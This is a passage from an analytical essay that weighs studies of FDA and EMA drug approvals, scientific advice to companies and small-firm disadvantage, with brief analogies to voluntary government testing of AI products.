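*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, working paper, 2004) tested the theory on 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Unlike most earlier studies, it included drugs the FDA had not approved. Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from firms with the largest sales, but only 15% of those from small firms.

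When researchers compared firms with similar numbers of earlier submissions to the FDA, large firms' advantage in approval speed shrank by 30% to 55%, depending on how the researchers counted mergers. This suggests that large firms got faster approval partly because the FDA knew them better. A firm with about six more earlier submissions than another could expect approval roughly three months sooner.

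Carpenter and colleagues found little sign that political influence explained the rest. Foreign firms, which cannot legally contribute to American campaigns, won approval about two months faster than domestic ones, and older firms did worse than younger ones. Lobbying spending had no consistent effect, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had lobbying figures only from 1997 onwards and used them for the whole period.

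The advantage of familiarity also halved after 1992, when a new law let the FDA charge companies fees and gave it targets for faster reviews. The advantage of size stayed about the same. This suggests that changing procedures can weaken one source of entrenchment without removing the others.

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker et al., 2010) tested whether the first drugs for a disease get faster approval, using 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved by the FDA. Later entrants waited longer. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of review. Differences between diseases explained much of this pattern and differences between firms did not, which fits pressure from patients better than capture of the FDA by companies.

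This later study left out drugs that never won approval, which may matter because the working paper's estimate of the large firms' advantage more than doubled when it included such drugs. Neither study directly measured the quality of applications, and more experienced firms may prepare better ones.

Both studies also begin when a company submits its application, after nearly all the consultation has taken place. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that much of the large firms' advantage may arise earlier, while companies are running trials and deciding whether to apply. Their results show that a regulator can favour established firms without being corrupt, but not whether early meetings make this better or worse.

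Familiarity might affect mistakes as well as speed. Carpenter and Ting's later model, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, lets companies decide how much testing to do before they apply. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve a bad product from a large firm and to reject a good one from a small firm, but the pattern reverses when testing is long.

### Private answers as an asset

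Another possible explanation for the link between earlier submissions and faster approval is that the firm learns about the FDA, rather than the FDA learning anything special about the firm. The firm might find out which measures of benefit the staff distrust, how much safety data they want, and which of their comments it can safely dispute.

Private consultation would add to this knowledge. A company with forty drugs may hold dozens of official replies from the agency, including replies about failed drugs that competitors may never see. When it plans its next kidney trial, it can look up what the agency said about urine protein last time. The company of twelve has to start from the beginning and may not know what to ask. It can hire a consultant who used to work for the large company, but then it is paying for knowledge its competitor already has. The September 2026 complaint about the White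 House's confidential AI framework was based on a similar worry.

Carpenter and colleagues thought this explanation less likely, mainly because of evidence from mergers. A merged company usually keeps its regulatory staff, so it has little to learn about the FDA, while the FDA has to get to know a new organisation. Earlier submissions made more difference for merged firms than for others, which the researchers took as a sign that the FDA was learning about the firms. But a merger also combines two companies' files and experience, so the result fits both explanations. The researchers said their evidence on this point was not definitive.

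Publishing the regulator's answers would help entrants catch up if it is the firm that learns from a consultation. If the regulator is instead learning about the firm, publication would help much less, and entrants would need more chances to become known to the regulator.

### The comparison with formal rules

Defenders of consultation reply that nearly every safety rule costs small firms proportionately more. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about rules that may well do good overall (discussed in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Large firms can bear the cost of proving to the FDA that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market.

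A start-up that consults should therefore be compared with one that faces the same rules but doesn't consult. The kidney company has to satisfy the FDA whether or not it holds a meeting. Without one, it still pays for the trials and also risks running the wrong one. With the earlier invented figures, even a 1% chance of running the wrong trial would justify the cost of the meeting.

This reply works well for medicines, where consultation is added to an existing legal requirement. Critics can still argue that incumbents gain more from each answer regulators give, or that they shaped the requirement in the first place. The reply is weaker for AI access agreements, which have no approval process for the advice to make easier. A start-up that declines a test saves the whole cost. It suffers only if customers, insurers or government buyers begin to expect a test, which would make the scheme effectively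 compulsory.

### The case that voluntary consultation changes little

Sceptics point out that a company can decline to take part, or ignore results it does not like. It can also release the product unchanged and advertise that the government tested it, even though the testers never declared it safe. Companies with nothing to hide will be the most willing to volunteer, so officials will spend much of their time on the products that least need testing. And if the testers depend on a company's goodwill for access to its next model, they may hesitate to criticise the last one.

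Campaigners for binding rules come closest to this view. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, and more than 90 other organisations launched a "People's AI Action Plan" in response to White House plans that they said the technology industry had written. One of them, Public Citizen, called for "rules and accountability". The coalition criticised the industry's influence and did not discuss voluntary testing, but its objection applies to any scheme whose terms a company can refuse. Some supporters of testing partly agree and want it backed by penalties.

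Sceptics also fear that voluntary schemes take the place of laws. A politician who can point to signed agreements feels less pressure to legislate, and companies can ask for time to let the agreements work. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would provide 100 units of protection and has a 60% chance of passing, for an expected 60 units. A voluntary scheme lowers that chance to 50% but provides 10 units if the law fails. The expected protection is now 50 units from the law and 5 from the scheme, or 55 in all, which leaves the public worse off. The scheme would have to provide at least 20 units to make up for the law's lower chance of passing.

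Companies might find such a scheme worth paying for. Salop and colleagues reason that to prevent a regulation, firms will spend up to what it would cost them. If the law in this example would cost the industry $1 billion, cutting its chance of passing by ten percentage points is worth $100 million, and a few weeks of testing would probably cost far less.

Supporters reply that voluntary practice often comes before law and makes the law easier to write. Legislators cannot sensibly require a test that nobody knows how to run, and a voluntary scheme gives officials methods, trained staff and examples of what goes wrong. In the invented example, if the scheme raised the chance of a law from 60% to 70%, expected protection would rise to 73 units. Groups such as the Federation of American Scientists asked the Senate to establish the US testing institute in law after it had begun as a voluntary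 body.

That was a request for a law, however, and even a law that followed would not settle the argument, because the voluntary testing that came before it could still have delayed it. To find out whether it had, researchers would have to compare similar countries or industries with and without a voluntary scheme, or find records of legislators citing the scheme as their reason to act or to wait.

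Companies that already pay for testing may come to support a law that makes their rivals pay too. Carpenter quotes the economist Kip Viscusi, who said that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to America's workplace limit for cotton dust once they had met it, presumably because the cost of meeting it discouraged newcomers. If AI developers did the same, voluntary testing would lead to the binding law its supporters hope for, but that law would also benefit incumbents, as Stigler would have expected.

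### What each view predicts

| Evidence | If consultation raises standards | If it entrenches incumbents | If it changes little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success of firms that consult, compared with similar firms that do not | Higher, and at least as much so for small firms | Higher mainly for large firms and repeat users | About the same |
| Harm after release | Less | Could go either way | About the same |
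| Entry by new firms | Steady or rising | Lower or later | Unaffected |
| Response to an unwelcome answer | The firm fixes the product | Large firms absorb the cost and small ones give up | The firm acts only if the fix is cheap or the law requires it |
| Later rules | Private answers become public guidance | Rules match what incumbents already do | Rules come late or not at all |

Some of these results could occur together. Medicines might become safer while fewer small companies made them. Supporters of consultation and critics who say it entrenches incumbents would then both be right about the facts, but would disagree about whether the trade-off was worth it. Consultation could also have a large effect in medicines and very little in AI.

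Supporters and entrenchment critics disagree most about who learns from a regulator's private answer to a firm. Supporters think the regulator passes the lesson on to other firms, and that newcomers gain most from asking because they know least. Critics think only the incumbent learns from the answer, and that a long relationship with a firm can make the regulator more lenient, as some of them say happened with the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Publication records and success rates by firm size are direct evidence on this dispute.

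Sceptics disagree with both supporters and entrenchment critics about how much power consultations have over companies. Supporters believe that a company will often fix a fault once it knows about it. Entrenchment critics also assume that consultations have real effects, though unwelcome ones. Sceptics expect a company to act on a finding only when ignoring it would hurt the company more. The best tests of this view are cases in which a fix was expensive, the release date was close and no law required the company to wait.

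## Who uses early advice from medicines regulators

Europe is the best place to check whether large firms consult regulators more than small ones do, because the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes figures on small companies' applications and requests for advice. Researchers there have also studied whether companies followed the agency's advice.

### Asking for advice and following it

The main study, published by Regnström and co-authors in 2010, covers 188 applications to sell a medicine in the EU that reached an outcome between 2004 and 2007. Of these, 137 (73%) won approval. The other 51 failed or were withdrawn by the company.

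The researchers looked at three choices that can cause a final trial to fail: the main measure of benefit, the comparison treatment and the statistical methods. Companies had taken advice on at least one of these in 59 cases. They compared the advice with the trials the companies then ran, and judged that the companies had followed it in 39 of the 59 cases.

| | Small companies | Medium-sized | Large |
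| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for advice | 26% | 33% | 46% |
| Followed it, among those that asked | 25% | 60% | 84% |
| Asked and followed, among all applications | 6.5% | 20% | 39% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Large companies were nearly twice as likely as small ones to ask for advice, but more than three times as likely to follow it.

"Small" has an unusual meaning here. *EMEA Performance Indicators Pre-Authorisation* (Aronsson, 2009), which presented an earlier version of the results, defined large companies as the world's 20 biggest drug firms by revenue, medium-sized ones as those ranked 21 to 150, and small ones as all the rest (EMEA was then the agency's abbreviation). It reported that large companies succeeded with 89% of their applications, medium-sized ones with 72% and small ones with 50%.

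In the published study, each step up in company size roughly tripled the odds of approval. (Odds are the ratio of approvals to failures, so three approvals for every failure are odds of 3.) Asking for advice made almost no difference by itself. Companies that followed the advice had about 15 times the odds of companies that never asked, though the plausible range is wide, from 2 to 111, because so few of them failed. Companies that asked but didn't follow the advice had about a sixth of the odds of those that never asked. Size and compliance each predicted success even when the researchers analysed them together, so compliance does not fully explain why large firms did better.

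Small companies' lower rate of following advice probably mattered more than their lower rate of asking for it. If they had asked as often as large companies but still followed the advice only 25% of the time, about 11.5% of their applications would have been based on trials that matched the agency's advice. If they had kept asking at their actual rate but followed the advice as often as large companies did, the figure would have been about 22%.

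The 25% figure is uncertain, however. It was 36% in Aronsson's version, and only about 16 applications from small companies had received advice, so each one moved the rate by six percentage points. Still, a gap of nearly 60 points between small and large firms is hard to explain by a few unusual cases.

### Why a small company might ignore the answer

The most obvious reason is lack of money. If the kidney company has raised €35 million, its founders can't pay for the €50 million trial, even if they understand the advice perfectly. They may run the short trial anyway and hope for a striking result.

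The advice can also come too late. Regnström reports that 56% of the EMA's advice requests in 2016 concerned medicines already in phase 3, and recommends that companies ask early and leave time for changes. A company that has already enrolled patients cannot easily switch to a different main measure or add a comparison group. It would have to start again, and a large firm is more likely to have the money to do so.

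Rare diseases also make the advice harder to follow. Companies followed it for 38% of orphan drugs and 77% of other medicines. If only a few hundred people in Europe have a disease, even a well-funded company cannot recruit the thousand patients a trial needs. Regnström notes that small companies mostly develop orphan drugs, so rare diseases may explain part of the gap between small and large firms.

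Whether companies seek advice also depends on the type of medicine. Applicants had sought advice for 48% of biological medicines, which come from living cells or organisms, but for only 16% of medicines based on known chemicals. A firm with a new version of an old drug can often rely on published guidelines.

None of these causes lies in the advice procedure. If the kidney company cannot pay for a four-year trial, its application is likely to fail whether or not it asks for advice, and by asking, the founders at least learn sooner that they need more money or a partner. The compliance figures are therefore good evidence that companies benefit unequally from advice, but weak evidence that advice entrenches incumbents. They also suggest that cheaper advice will not help much if a company cannot afford to follow it.

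### Twenty years of help for small firms

The EU tried to make advice cheaper and easier for small firms to use. A regulation of December 2005 described the steps before authorisation, including seeking scientific advice, as the main hurdles for these firms, and it led to a special office for them at the EMA. The regulation also offers them lower or deferred fees, help with procedures, and translation of some required documents (Mezher, 2015, *EMA Boasts Success of Tools for Small- and Medium-Sized Companies*).

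To qualify, a company must have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. According to EMA (2026), 1,922 companies were on the register in 2025, and 38% had fewer than ten employees.

The agency refuses the discount to a small firm that applies under contract for a larger one, so incumbents can't get it by applying through start-ups. But small companies outside Europe can get the discount through a European consultancy if the consultancy is also small. The discounts continue under the fee rules that took effect in 2025, but the EMA gives no advice until it has received full payment, as Ballotti explains in *EMA support to SMEs*.

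Gaffney (2013), in *European Regulators Highlight Surge of Small Businesses Seeking Scientific Advice*, reported that 64% of small companies sought advice in 2012, up from 41% in earlier years. Between 2021 and 2025, small companies made 710 of the 3,085 requests for scientific advice (23%) and 243 of the 675 requests about orphan drugs (36%). They submitted about 20% of new applications over roughly the same period, so by that measure they now request at least their share of advice.

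The comparison slightly overstates small companies' use of advice, because many of them are developing drugs that will never reach an application but still need advice. More than a thousand companies on the register have a product in development, and together they made about 140 requests a year for ordinary scientific advice. No company needs advice every year, but some of these have probably never asked for it.

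The EMA surveyed small companies in 2024 and published the results in *Outcome of SME Office survey on the implementation of the SME regulation* (2025). Some 69% of the 266 respondents knew at least something about the fee relief available before authorisation, and 46% had never used it. Respondents cited regulatory burden (20%) and access to finance (19%) as main challenges for small firms more often than regulatory fees (13%). Nearly all the respondents were or had been on the EMA's register, so the survey largely missed the firms that critics worry about most, those that have never heard of the SME Office.

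### Success rates

More small companies ask for advice than before, but it is much less clear that more of them succeed. The table uses figures in EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) for small companies' applications to sell human medicines. Withdrawals count as failures in the success rate.

| Year | Positive opinions | Negative opinions | Withdrawn | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
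| 2021 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 73% |
| 2022 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 42% |
| 2023 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 2024 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| 2025 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 50% |

Small companies submit so few applications that one year's success rate means little. EMA listed higher success rates among the highlights in its *SME office annual report* for 2024, but the rate fell to 50% the next year. Over all five years, 39 of small companies' 61 applications (64%) succeeded. Mezher gives 62% for 2011 to 2014, so the rate has hardly changed in a decade.

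The EMA's *Report on the European Medicines Agency roundtable with stakeholders* (2025) gives a more favourable figure, a 73% success rate for small companies from 2021 to 2025, up from 63% in the previous five years. The roundtable took place in October 2025, before the year's results were complete. The 73% figure may also include veterinary medicines, for which small companies had an 80% success rate.

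Small companies' applications still succeed much less often than other companies'. Gaffney reported success rates of 53% for small companies and 78% for all applicants in 2012. For 2025, EMA's *Key figures in 2025* lists 104 positive opinions, 7 negative ones and 20 withdrawals across all companies, a success rate of 79%. Without small companies, the rate would be 83%.

Most of the 2025 gap between small companies and others comes from withdrawals. Small companies withdrew 6 of 14 applications, while other companies withdrew 14 of 117. The EMA says companies usually withdraw because their data are too weak to support authorisation. Scientific advice is supposed to prevent this, so the gap's persistence counts against the idea that more requests for advice will close it. The gap may exist partly because other applicants submit more copies of existing medicines, which carry less risk, and because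 small firms have moved into harder diseases.

The EMA's yearly figures for small companies do not show how many followed the advice they received. But participants at the 2025 roundtable thought the agency should do more for small firms between receiving advice and applying, when they have to find the money and run the trial.

### Slower reviews of cancer drugs

Research on cancer drugs shows in more detail what happens after a small company applies. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* (Garsen, Steenhof and Zwiers, 2021) examined 96 applications that received an opinion from the EMA's committee between 2010 and 2019. It counted a company as small if it had fewer than 500 employees, a much broader definition than the EMA's.

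Small companies in this group obtained scientific advice about as often as other applicants, for nine of their 11 applications (82%) compared with 69 of the other 85 (81%). But excluding drugs on the EMA's fast track, small companies waited an average of 483 days for an opinion, compared with 356 for other applicants. Only 40% of small companies' applications succeeded, compared with 93% of the others.

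Nearly all the extra time came from "clock stops". The EMA has 210 days to assess an ordinary application, but it stops counting while the company answers its questions. Garsen and colleagues suggest that large companies often have a team that looks for weak points in an application and starts extra studies before anyone asks. A small company may have to wait for answers from a contract manufacturer and a contract research firm.

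The gap already existed in 2008. EMEA (2009) reported that small companies whose applications finished that year had spent a median of 250 days on their answers, compared with 189 for all applicants. The gap seems to have lasted. Basto, Karaya and Zwiers (2026), in *Trends in oncology marketing applications in the European Union*, studied 60 more cancer applications, from 2020 to early 2025. Reviews took 525 days for small companies, 402 for medium-sized companies and 352 for large ones. Among companies that had taken advice, reviews still took 510 days for small companies and 337 for large ones.

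These delays differ from those in Carpenter's theory, where a regulator takes longer over firms it does not know. In Europe the law limits the regulator's time, and the companies account for the rest of the delay. The two explanations can overlap, though, since an agency unsure about a firm may ask it more questions.

Since September 2024 the EMA's committee has systematically examined how long clock stops last. Shorter stops would get good drugs to patients sooner, but a small company that cannot answer the regulator's questions in time might have to withdraw its application. If so, a reform meant to speed up every review would favour firms with large regulatory departments.

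The cancer study also provides some evidence on whether following advice helps. Of the ten small-company applications outside the fast track, six had followed the EMA's advice, and four of those succeeded while two failed. The other four had followed the advice only partly, ignored it or never asked for it, and all of them failed. This is only suggestive, because even if following advice made no difference, all four successes would fall among those six about one time in 14 by chance. Garsen and colleagues, who worked for a firm that advises companies on regulation, recommend that small companies seek advice and follow it.

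Large and medium-sized companies seemed to need early advice less. All 16 of the applications they submitted without it succeeded. Most of the drugs submitted to the EMA without advice belonged to classes it already knew, so these companies may have had little to ask.

The study left out withdrawn applications. Its authors think this may have made larger companies look better than they were, because an experienced firm is more likely to recognise a hopeless case and withdraw before the committee votes.

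### What the EMA objects to

A major objection is a problem serious enough to block authorisation unless the company resolves it. Amaouche, Casaert Salome and colleagues (2018), in *Marketing authorisation applications submitted to the European Medicines Agency*, analysed those the EMA raised to small companies' applications between 2011 and 2015. According to a summary by Garsen and colleagues, 66% of the 64 applications succeeded. The EMA raised major objections about evidence of benefit in 80% of cases, about manufacturing quality in 73% and about safety in 48%.

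Manufacturing problems were common but less often prevented authorisation. A company that has not shown it can make every batch to the same standard can usually run more tests while the regulator pauses its review, but it cannot rerun a four-year trial in that time. Weak evidence that the drug worked was the main obstacle to authorisation, and objections to the choice of outcome measure were among those most closely linked to rejection.

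That is the kidney company's problem with urine protein, and it is one of the three choices that Regnström and co-authors examined. Good advice given early enough could have helped with many of these objections, though it would not have rescued a drug with little or no benefit. But the 2018 study covered only small companies, so it does not show that large ones make fewer such mistakes.

### Meetings with the FDA

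The same comparison is much harder to make in the United States. The FDA's yearly performance reports count formal meetings with drug companies by type and record how often the agency met its deadlines, but they do not break the meetings down by company size. Readers therefore cannot tell whether small firms get a proportionate share of meetings or are more likely than large firms to receive only a written reply.

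Meeting fees are unlikely to keep small companies from seeking early advice, since their main expense is expert help. The FDA charges no separate fee for a pre-IND meeting or for the equivalent consultation on a medical device. For ordinary new drugs, it charges fees for applications and approved products, and it can waive the application fee for the first drug from a company with fewer than 500 employees.

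A written reply saves some of that expense, but the company loses the chance to ask what an ambiguous answer means. A company with dozens of earlier replies can probably work out the meaning from those, while a newcomer may have to submit another request.

Staff shortages could widen this difference. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. Fewer or later meetings would probably hurt a company with one drug and enough money for a year more than an incumbent that can work on something else while it waits. Without a breakdown by company size, outsiders cannot check whether the difference has widened.

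## Whether following advice makes products safer or only easier to approve

The EMA usually judges its advice by whether medicines are approved. In a 2017 talk for small companies, Regnström said the advice was meant to help bring in new, safe and effective medicines, and used success rates to assess whether it did. The most striking rates came from *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, a 2015 study by Hofer, Jakobsson, Zafiropoulos and colleagues.

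### Approvals at the EMA

The study covers 232 applications from 2008 to 2012, of which 168 (72%) won approval. Companies had taken relevant advice on 143 of the 232, and 106 of those (74%) won approval, compared with 62 (70%) of the 89 without advice.

Taking advice was therefore associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide nearly half the time. Timing also explains part of the gap, because success rates and the use of advice both rose over the period.

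| Year | Approved, with advice | Approved, without advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 21 of 34 (62%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| 2009 | 21 of 31 (68%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| 2010 | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| 2011 | 26 of 30 (87%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| 2012 | 26 of 32 (81%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |

Comparing applications only with others from the same year cuts the gap to about two points. Asking for advice made almost no difference in the 2004–2007 applications either.

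For 118 of the 143 applications, the researchers could compare the company's final trials with the agency's recommendations to see whether the company had followed them. They scored the same three choices as in the earlier study (main measure of benefit, comparison treatment and statistics). They also found that 79 of the 118 plans (67%) that companies had originally brought to the agency were deficient, meaning that the trial would not have supported a later decision on the medicine.

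| Original plan | What the company did | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable | Followed the advice | 32 of 38 (84%) |
| Acceptable | Changed its main measure anyway | 1 of 1 |
| Deficient | Changed it as advised | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Deficient | Did not | 12 of 29 (41%) |

Companies that fixed a deficient plan succeeded as often as those whose plan was sound from the start, while those that left a deficient plan unchanged succeeded less than half as often. The groups were small, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 24 to 65 percentage points, but it is too large to be explained by chance.

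The paper's figures agree except in one place. The table above and the paper's two charts that split applications by the timing of the advice imply that 75 of the 88 companies that followed advice won approval, but the chart for all applications gives 74. This difference only changes the approval rate from 85% to 84%. In his talk, Regnström rounded the rate up to "almost 90%".

### Who follows advice

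If the advice caused the whole 45-point gap, about 21 of the 50 companies that changed their plans (41%) would have won approval without it, and 22 more won approval because of it. Without those 22, only 66 of the 118 companies (56%) would have won approval. But companies that never asked for advice succeeded 70% of the time. Either the advised medicines were much harder cases, or the advice made the difference for far fewer than 22 companies.

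Some of them probably were harder, since unusual drugs raise more questions. But large companies also ask for advice more often, and they succeed more often anyway. The real number of rescues could be anywhere from a handful to nearly all 22.

The EMA's objections give a better clue to whether following advice makes products safer. Companies that ignored the advice faced an average of 9.58 major objections during review, compared with 5.16 for those that followed it. Reviews also took longer for companies that ignored the advice, at 428 days compared with 367.

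| Average major objections about | Followed advice | Did not | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing quality and pre-clinical work | 1.64 | 4.25 | 2.61 |
| Evidence of benefit | 2.66 | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| Safety in patients | 0.86 | 1.42 | 0.56 |

If better trial design explained the difference, most of it should appear in the second row. Instead, 59% of it concerns manufacturing and laboratory or animal work, which the researchers did not score. Choosing a better comparison treatment, for example, would not prevent a contaminated batch. The most likely explanation is that companies that ignored the clinical advice were weaker overall, perhaps because they lacked money or experienced staff. This pattern is consistent with such a selection effect but does not prove it, because the same companies may also have ignored advice about manufacturing.

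The timing of the advice also mattered. Of the 90 companies advised before their final trials, 20 did not follow the advice, and 11 of those 20 still won approval. Of the 28 advised during the trials, 10 did not follow it, and only 2 of those 10 won approval. Mid-trial advice often comes too late to act on, whereas a company that rejects early advice has had the chance to think it over. More than half of the early dissenters won approval, which suggests that some of them were right or that the agency had asked for more than it needed.

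### The adviser as judge

EMA staff and members of the working party that drafts the agency's advice carried out the study, according to EMWA's *Scientific advice leads to stronger applications from industry* (2015), which reprinted the agency's announcement. The outcome they measured is a bigger problem than their involvement, because the committee that adopts the advice later gives its opinion on the medicine, and some members of the working party also sit on that committee.

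The EMA's approval rates could arise even if following its advice did not benefit patients. For example, officials might prefer one of two equally good measures of kidney function, and approve 86% of the products whose trials used it but only 41% of the rest.

The EMA is unlikely to base approval merely on whether a company followed its advice. The advice deals with plans, as *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* explains, and the committee later judges the data, weighing benefits against risks and uncertainties. A company can follow every recommendation and still find that its drug doesn't work. The committee also doesn't treat the advice as binding, since it approved 12 of the 29 medicines whose companies had left a deficient plan unchanged.

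*EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018), an editorial in the French drug bulletin Prescrire, argues that a public agency should set its requirements for measures, methods and comparison treatments in published guidelines rather than in confidential advice tailored to help a company avoid failure.

Researchers could run a cleaner test by looking at decisions from bodies that took no part in the advice. For medicines on which the EMA had advised, they could compare companies' results at the FDA, or with the bodies that decide whether European health services should pay for the medicines. If companies that followed the EMA's advice also did better there, the advice had probably improved the evidence and not just its fit with one committee's preferences. The researchers would have to exclude companies that consulted the EMA and the other body together, which the EMA allows and encourages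 companies to consider.

Even then, they would mostly be testing whether medicines work, because all three choices that Hofer and colleagues scored bear mainly on benefit. Benefit matters to safety too, because a patient on a useless drug suffers its side effects for nothing, and a fair comparison can show that a new drug does more harm than the old one. But a company could follow the advice on all three choices and still sell a drug that damages the liver of one patient in 10,000. The lower number of safety objections in the table is not conclusive evidence of safer drugs either, since an objection may mean only that data are missing.

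### First-round decisions at the FDA

The FDA hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to find out why some new drugs won approval in the first round of review while others needed two or more. The firm's *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006) covered 77 applications from fiscal years 2002 to 2004. A second report of the same name (2008) extended the work to 185 applications and the period to 2007.

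The consultants went through the FDA's files on each drug and talked to its staff. For the second report they also sat in on internal meetings about 41 applications and interviewed 20 companies. They did not assess the science, so they could not tell whether a drug failed because of the process or because it was a poor drug. Their outcome, success in the first round, is also narrow, because a first refusal is often only a delay. Half of the 185 applications succeeded in the first round, and 37 of the other 92 had won approval by the end of the study.

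The relevant meetings are the end-of-phase-2 meeting, when a company can still change its final trials, and the pre-application meeting, when it no longer can.

| Approved in the first round | With the meeting | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of phase 2, 2002–2004 | 52% of 46 | 29% of 21 |
| End of phase 2, 2005–2007 | 44% of 66 | 79% of 19 |
| Pre-application, 2002–2004 | 47% | 33% |
| Pre-application, 2005–2007 | 39 of 77 | 5 of 8 |

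In 2006 the consultants concluded that end-of-phase-2 meetings improved a drug's chances of approval. Two years later they found the opposite, which they called surprising but did not explain.

A meeting with the FDA is very unlikely to cut a drug's chances of success nearly in half. By 2005–2007 almost four in five applicants held the meeting, and the few that skipped it may have had drugs so familiar, or so plainly effective, that there was little to discuss. The earlier result, which favors consultation, rests on poorer records. According to a footnote in the 2008 report, those files held little or no information about early meetings, so some companies that seemed to have skipped the meeting may have held one. Over the whole six years, the success rates were almost equal, at 50% with the meeting (59 of 119 applications) and 52% without it (34 of 66).

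In the 2008 report, companies with an earlier FDA approval succeeded in the first round 55% of the time, compared with 38% for newcomers.

| Approved in the first round, 2002–2007 | With the meeting | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers, end of phase 2 | 11 of 25 (44%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Experienced, end of phase 2 | 48 of 94 (51%) | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| Newcomers, pre-application | 16 of 44 (36%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
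| Experienced, pre-application | 61 of 112 (54%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |

The first two rows fit the supporters' claim that newcomers gain most, and newcomers were also much more likely to skip the end-of-phase-2 meeting. This is weak evidence, though, because chance could account for any of these gaps and newcomers did slightly worse when they held the later meeting.

The consultants' evidence on faults is more informative. In 2005–2007, the FDA recorded a major deficiency before submission in 43 cases, and 17 of those applications (40%) still won first-round approval. When it first recorded a major deficiency during the review, three of 16 applications (19%) won first-round approval. That is roughly what one would expect if early warnings give companies time to fix faults, although faults that show up early may simply be easier to fix.

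In the 2006 report, companies had not resolved the problem by the FDA's first decision in 71% of the applications where an important one was identified before submission. Booz Allen Hamilton suggested that a company may not have grasped how serious the problem was, may have disagreed, may have been unwilling to delay its application, or may have wanted the FDA's full list of complaints before dealing with any of them.

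Meetings also did not always reveal faults. At the time, pre-application meetings dealt largely with the format of the paperwork. The meeting for one drug did not address an unsuitable main measure of benefit, and the meeting for another did not address a high rate of tumours in animals, though the information was probably available in both cases.

The reports also show that successful applicants averaged 57 exchanges with the FDA during the review itself, while unsuccessful ones averaged 45. The FDA talked more to the successful companies because it was about to approve their drugs. The extra exchanges came near the end of the review, and about 70% of them concerned labels and studies to be done after approval, so the difference is not evidence that talking to the agency helps.

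### Meetings before human trials

The FDA's most impressive figures come from Pariser, then its associate director for rare diseases. Among drugs approved from 2010 to 2012, pre-IND meetings seemed to save over three years for all drugs and six years, or about half the total, for rare-disease drugs.

These are plain averages, not adjusted for the type of drug or company. Sampling by approval date may also exaggerate the difference. Of two drugs approved in 2011, one that took five years would have entered trials in 2006, and one that took fifteen would have entered in 1996. If pre-IND meetings were less common in 1996, the slower drug is less likely to have had one, so meetings will seem to speed up development even if they have no effect. Pariser noted that many factors affect how long a drug takes. One meeting could plausibly save some months, but not six years.

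### Intensive guidance for breakthrough drugs

A stronger test became possible in 2012, when Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation for drugs that treat serious conditions and show early signs of being substantially better than existing treatments. FDA staff, including senior managers, give their developers intensive guidance on whom to enrol in trials, what to measure and what to compare the drug with. The legal standard for approval stays the same. Other companies can still hold ordinary meetings with the FDA, so a study of the designation compares intensive consultation with the usual amount, not with none.

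Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, examined 396 new drugs approved between 2006 and 2018, of which 60 had the breakthrough designation. (One of the four economists works at the FDA.) The FDA gives the designation to the most promising drugs, so comparing the 60 directly with other drugs would be misleading. The economists instead looked for drugs from before the programme that would probably have qualified. They matched drugs on the type of disease, molecule and company, any severe safety warning at approval, and use of the FDA's other schemes for speeding up important medicines. They found 23 earlier matches for the 60 breakthrough drugs and, by the same method, 109 for 167 recent drugs without the designation.

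They then compared the change over time in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their model is

expected time = exp(α + β × B + λ × B × A + controls)

B is 1 for breakthrough drugs and their lookalikes and 0 for the rest, and A is 1 for drugs whose companies applied after the programme began. The controls include the year of approval, to account for general trends. β measures any lasting difference between the two kinds of drug, so λ measures what changed for breakthrough drugs once the programme existed.

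Suppose, using invented figures, that similar earlier drugs took 40 months and the breakthrough drugs took 34, a ratio of 0.85. Over the same period, the time for ordinary drugs rose from 50 months to 55, a ratio of 1.10. Dividing 0.85 by 1.10 gives 0.77, so the breakthrough drugs took 23% less time than the general trend would predict.

The actual estimate is also 23%, whether time is counted from the start of phase 2 trials or from the start of phase 3 to the application. In a simpler model, the saving between the start of phase 3 and the application is 356 days. The economists kept the 23% figure in their 2026 published version.

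Two checks suggest that the guidance caused the speedup. The designation did not shorten the FDA's own review, and was never meant to. Drugs in an older scheme called Fast Track, which offers nearly the same benefits apart from the intensive guidance, did not speed up after 2012.

The economists' matching is weak because the FDA awards the designation for strong early results, and none of the characteristics they matched on directly measures how strong those results were. If a drug shrinks most patients' tumours, its developer can probably prove that it works in a shorter trial, whoever gives the advice. *FDA breakthrough therapy designation reduced late-stage drug development time* (2024), a study in Health Affairs, partly addresses this problem. FDA experts picked its comparison drugs, and the programme still shortened the time between the end-of-phase-2 meeting and approval. Experts can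 take account of things an algorithm misses, but these ones worked for the agency that runs the programme.

Chandra and colleagues also found that the saving in phase 3 was larger for companies with less experience of bringing drugs to market. This is better evidence than the FDA's meeting records that newcomers gain more from a regulator's time, at least when they get a lot of it.

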